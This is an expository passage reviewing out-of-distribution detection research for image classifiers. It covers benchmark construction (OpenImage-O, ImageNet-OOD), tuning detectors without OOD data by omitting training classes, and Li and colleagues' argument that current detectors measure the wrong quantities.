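Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O from 125,436 Open Images photographs to avoid selecting images by category name. The photographs come from Flickr and were not collected with a fixed list of search terms. For each one, a classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes, and at least two people independently judged whether the image belonged to any of them. The set includes only images they agreed were OOD. An image of an ImageNet object outside the ten proposed classes could still be included, which may explain some of the remaining 4.9%.

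They also worried that a set with a single theme, like Textures, is easy to "hack", meaning that a method can do well by exploiting one peculiarity of the images. As an indicator of this, they used the gap between the best and the average AUROC of nine methods on BiT. The last column gives the same gap calculated from their results for a ViT.

| OOD set | Gap on BiT | Gap on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
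| OpenImage-O | 5.61 points | 1.79 points |
| iNaturalist | 6.06 points | 1.17 points |
| Textures | 10.52 points | 3.07 points |
| ImageNet-O | 14.39 points | 3.87 points |

Textures and ImageNet-O have the largest gaps on both networks, which supports the concern about narrow sets. But all the gaps are much smaller on the ViT, so they depend on the network as well as the images. They also depend on which nine methods are compared, and a large gap may simply mean that one method is better. On BiT, ViM's largest gains over energy came on the two sets that are easiest to hack according to the ViM paper's own indicator.

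### Tuning a detector without knowing what it will meet

Most shaping methods have at least one setting, such as a percentile, and the best value depends on OOD images that the user doesn't have. For ReAct, Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles on images of random noise and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. OpenOOD supplies real images for tuning, from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks. It also uses both collections as test sets, so part of the test resembles the tuning data. Guglielmo and Masana report results for other shaping methods at their best settings, which overstates how well those methods would work for a user without OOD images.

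Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, use some of the training classes as substitutes for OOD data:

1. Pick M training classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the others. Repeat this with several random choices.
2. For each copy, treat images of the omitted classes as OOD and images of the remaining classes as ID.
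3. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all copies.
4. Do this for several values of M, and keep the M whose settings do best on newly drawn images.
5. Use those settings on the original network, which was trained on all classes.

The table shows how much the choice of tuning data matters for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each value is an average AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets, calculated from the published results. The adversarial images are ID images with small changes that increase the classifier's loss. PLF is the seven-parameter function from the information-theoretic framework.

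| Detector | Settings | Random noise | Adversarial images | Omitted classes | OpenOOD's tuning images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 1 | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| ReAct | 1 | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| KNN | 1 | 71.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| VRA | 3 | 82.3% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| PLF | 7 | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% | 87.9% |

ReAct ranks second and VRA fourth when the methods are tuned on noise, but they trade places when OpenOOD's images are used instead, even with the same network and test. Tuning on noise doesn't lower ReAct's score here, but on CIFAR-100 it gives an average of 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for tuning on omitted classes. The gap on CIFAR-100 is larger for PLF, at 67.6% against 80.9%, probably because its seven settings can fit closely to noise that looks nothing like the test images.

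Omitting classes works clearly better than using noise or adversarial images to tune VRA and PLF, the two detectors with several settings. Mondal and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable to those from tuning with real OOD images, but VRA loses almost 3 points on this ResNet-50. They also write that PLF has the best result on all five ImageNet sets for this network, although their table shows it is best on three.

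A weakness of step 4 is that each M creates a different detection problem, so the highest AUROC may come from the easiest problem rather than the best settings. For ASH, KNN and PLF on ImageNet-200, the final reported results match the M that had the lowest average test AUROC of the four tried, or tied for the lowest. The loss was less than a point for each method.

The procedure also requires the training data and a lot of computation. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues used six values of M with five random choices each, which means training 30 extra networks. A user who has only the trained network can't do this.

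### What an average can hide

The choice of tuning images can also improve a detector on one kind of OOD image while making it worse on another. When PLF was tuned on omitted ImageNet classes instead of OpenOOD's images, its AUROC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 rose from 76.82% to 78.08% on near-OOD sets but fell from 95.27% to 91.90% on far-OOD sets. This makes sense because omitted ImageNet classes look much like the remaining ones, while OpenOOD's tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which belongs to the far-OOD group. A paper that reported only near-OOD results would show only the improvement.

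Even separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD can hide opposite results on individual test sets. On CIFAR-10, Ranked Activation Shift changes the energy score's far-OOD average by less than 0.1 points because losses on MNIST and SVHN nearly cancel gains of 2.73 points on Textures and 2.42 on Places365. On ImageNet, the method gains 3.45 points on NINCO but loses 0.80 on SSB-Hard, both near-OOD sets.

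*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduces a test set of ImageNet-21K classes, hand-picked to avoid unnecessary differences in style from ImageNet-1K. On this set, the improvements of many recent algorithms disappeared. The paper concludes that many detectors respond more to covariate shift, such as a change in style, than to semantic shift, meaning a new class. They may therefore reject a familiar object in an unusual style and accept a new object in a familiar style.

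Contamination could explain some of this. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 20% to 53% of the images in five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, and concluded that only checking individual images can produce a clean and difficult set. *ImageNet-OOD* relies on manual class selection, which removes overlapping categories but can miss ImageNet objects in the background.

### Do these methods measure the wrong thing?

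Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to identify unknown ones, a more basic objection that better tests would not settle. Training favors features that separate the known classes from each other, so a network that distinguishes cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog matches some of its truck features. In the two-class example, an unfamiliar image could produce exactly the same features as the familiar input, (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1), and Energy, ReAct, SCALE and ViM would then each give both inputs the same score.

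Li and colleagues produced a case close to this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting dogs, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues argue that existing detectors measure something other than whether an input is OOD. Feature-based methods measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and logit-based methods measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. An ImageNet photograph that shows several classes makes the classifier unsure even though it is ID. In their tests, logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60% when used to separate such photographs from the *ImageNet-OOD* images.

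The opposite error occurs when the classifier is confident about an OOD image. Li and colleagues give the example of the "striped" category of Textures, where logit-based scores did no better than chance. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the striped images often show zebras, an ImageNet class, which weakens the example.

Combining features and logits, as ViM does, helps only if scores based on each fail on different images. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalized Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the single scores either.

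To estimate how much information the features contain, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same sets. They treat the gap between this oracle's AUROC and 100% as an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid. On *ImageNet-OOD*, the gap was still over 5% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

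A linear classifier can't use everything in the features, so calling its error irreducible is too strong. Suppose one feature is close to 0 for ID images and close to either −3 or 3 for OOD images. No single cut-off on that feature separates the groups, but a cut-off on its absolute value does. The Mahalanobis distance and ViM's residual are nonlinear in the same way. Any ImageNet objects left in the OOD images would also add to the measured error.

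### The best reply, and what it leaves standing

Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis score an unfair advantage by choosing its principal components from ID and OOD features together and keeping the number of components that worked best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the ViTs, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. This suggests that the networks had learned much of what was needed to detect the new classes, but the ordinary score did not use it.

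The three-class network is also an extreme case. A network that has to separate a thousand classes needs many more features, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. For example, broader training can teach a network to recognize the fur seals that the ViT accepted as familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, correctly identified 92% of the fur seals.

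The reply doesn't explain how to find the useful directions without OOD data. In a ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for *ImageNet-OOD* improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM chooses its directions from ID data alone, and with the ViTs it performed little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score on *ImageNet-OOD*.

This difficulty isn't specific to classifiers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD increases with the ratio

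$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD inputs. VRA's optimal function contains the same ratio for single activations. ID data can reveal the denominator at most, so every method without OOD examples has to make some assumption about the numerator. Li and colleagues found that a better model of the denominator can even make detection worse. When they deliberately degraded a Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's features, its fit to the ID data declined but its detection of OOD images improved.

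Adding OOD examples to the training data helps mainly with images similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unknown" class. The network recognized bottles and cans as unknown but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
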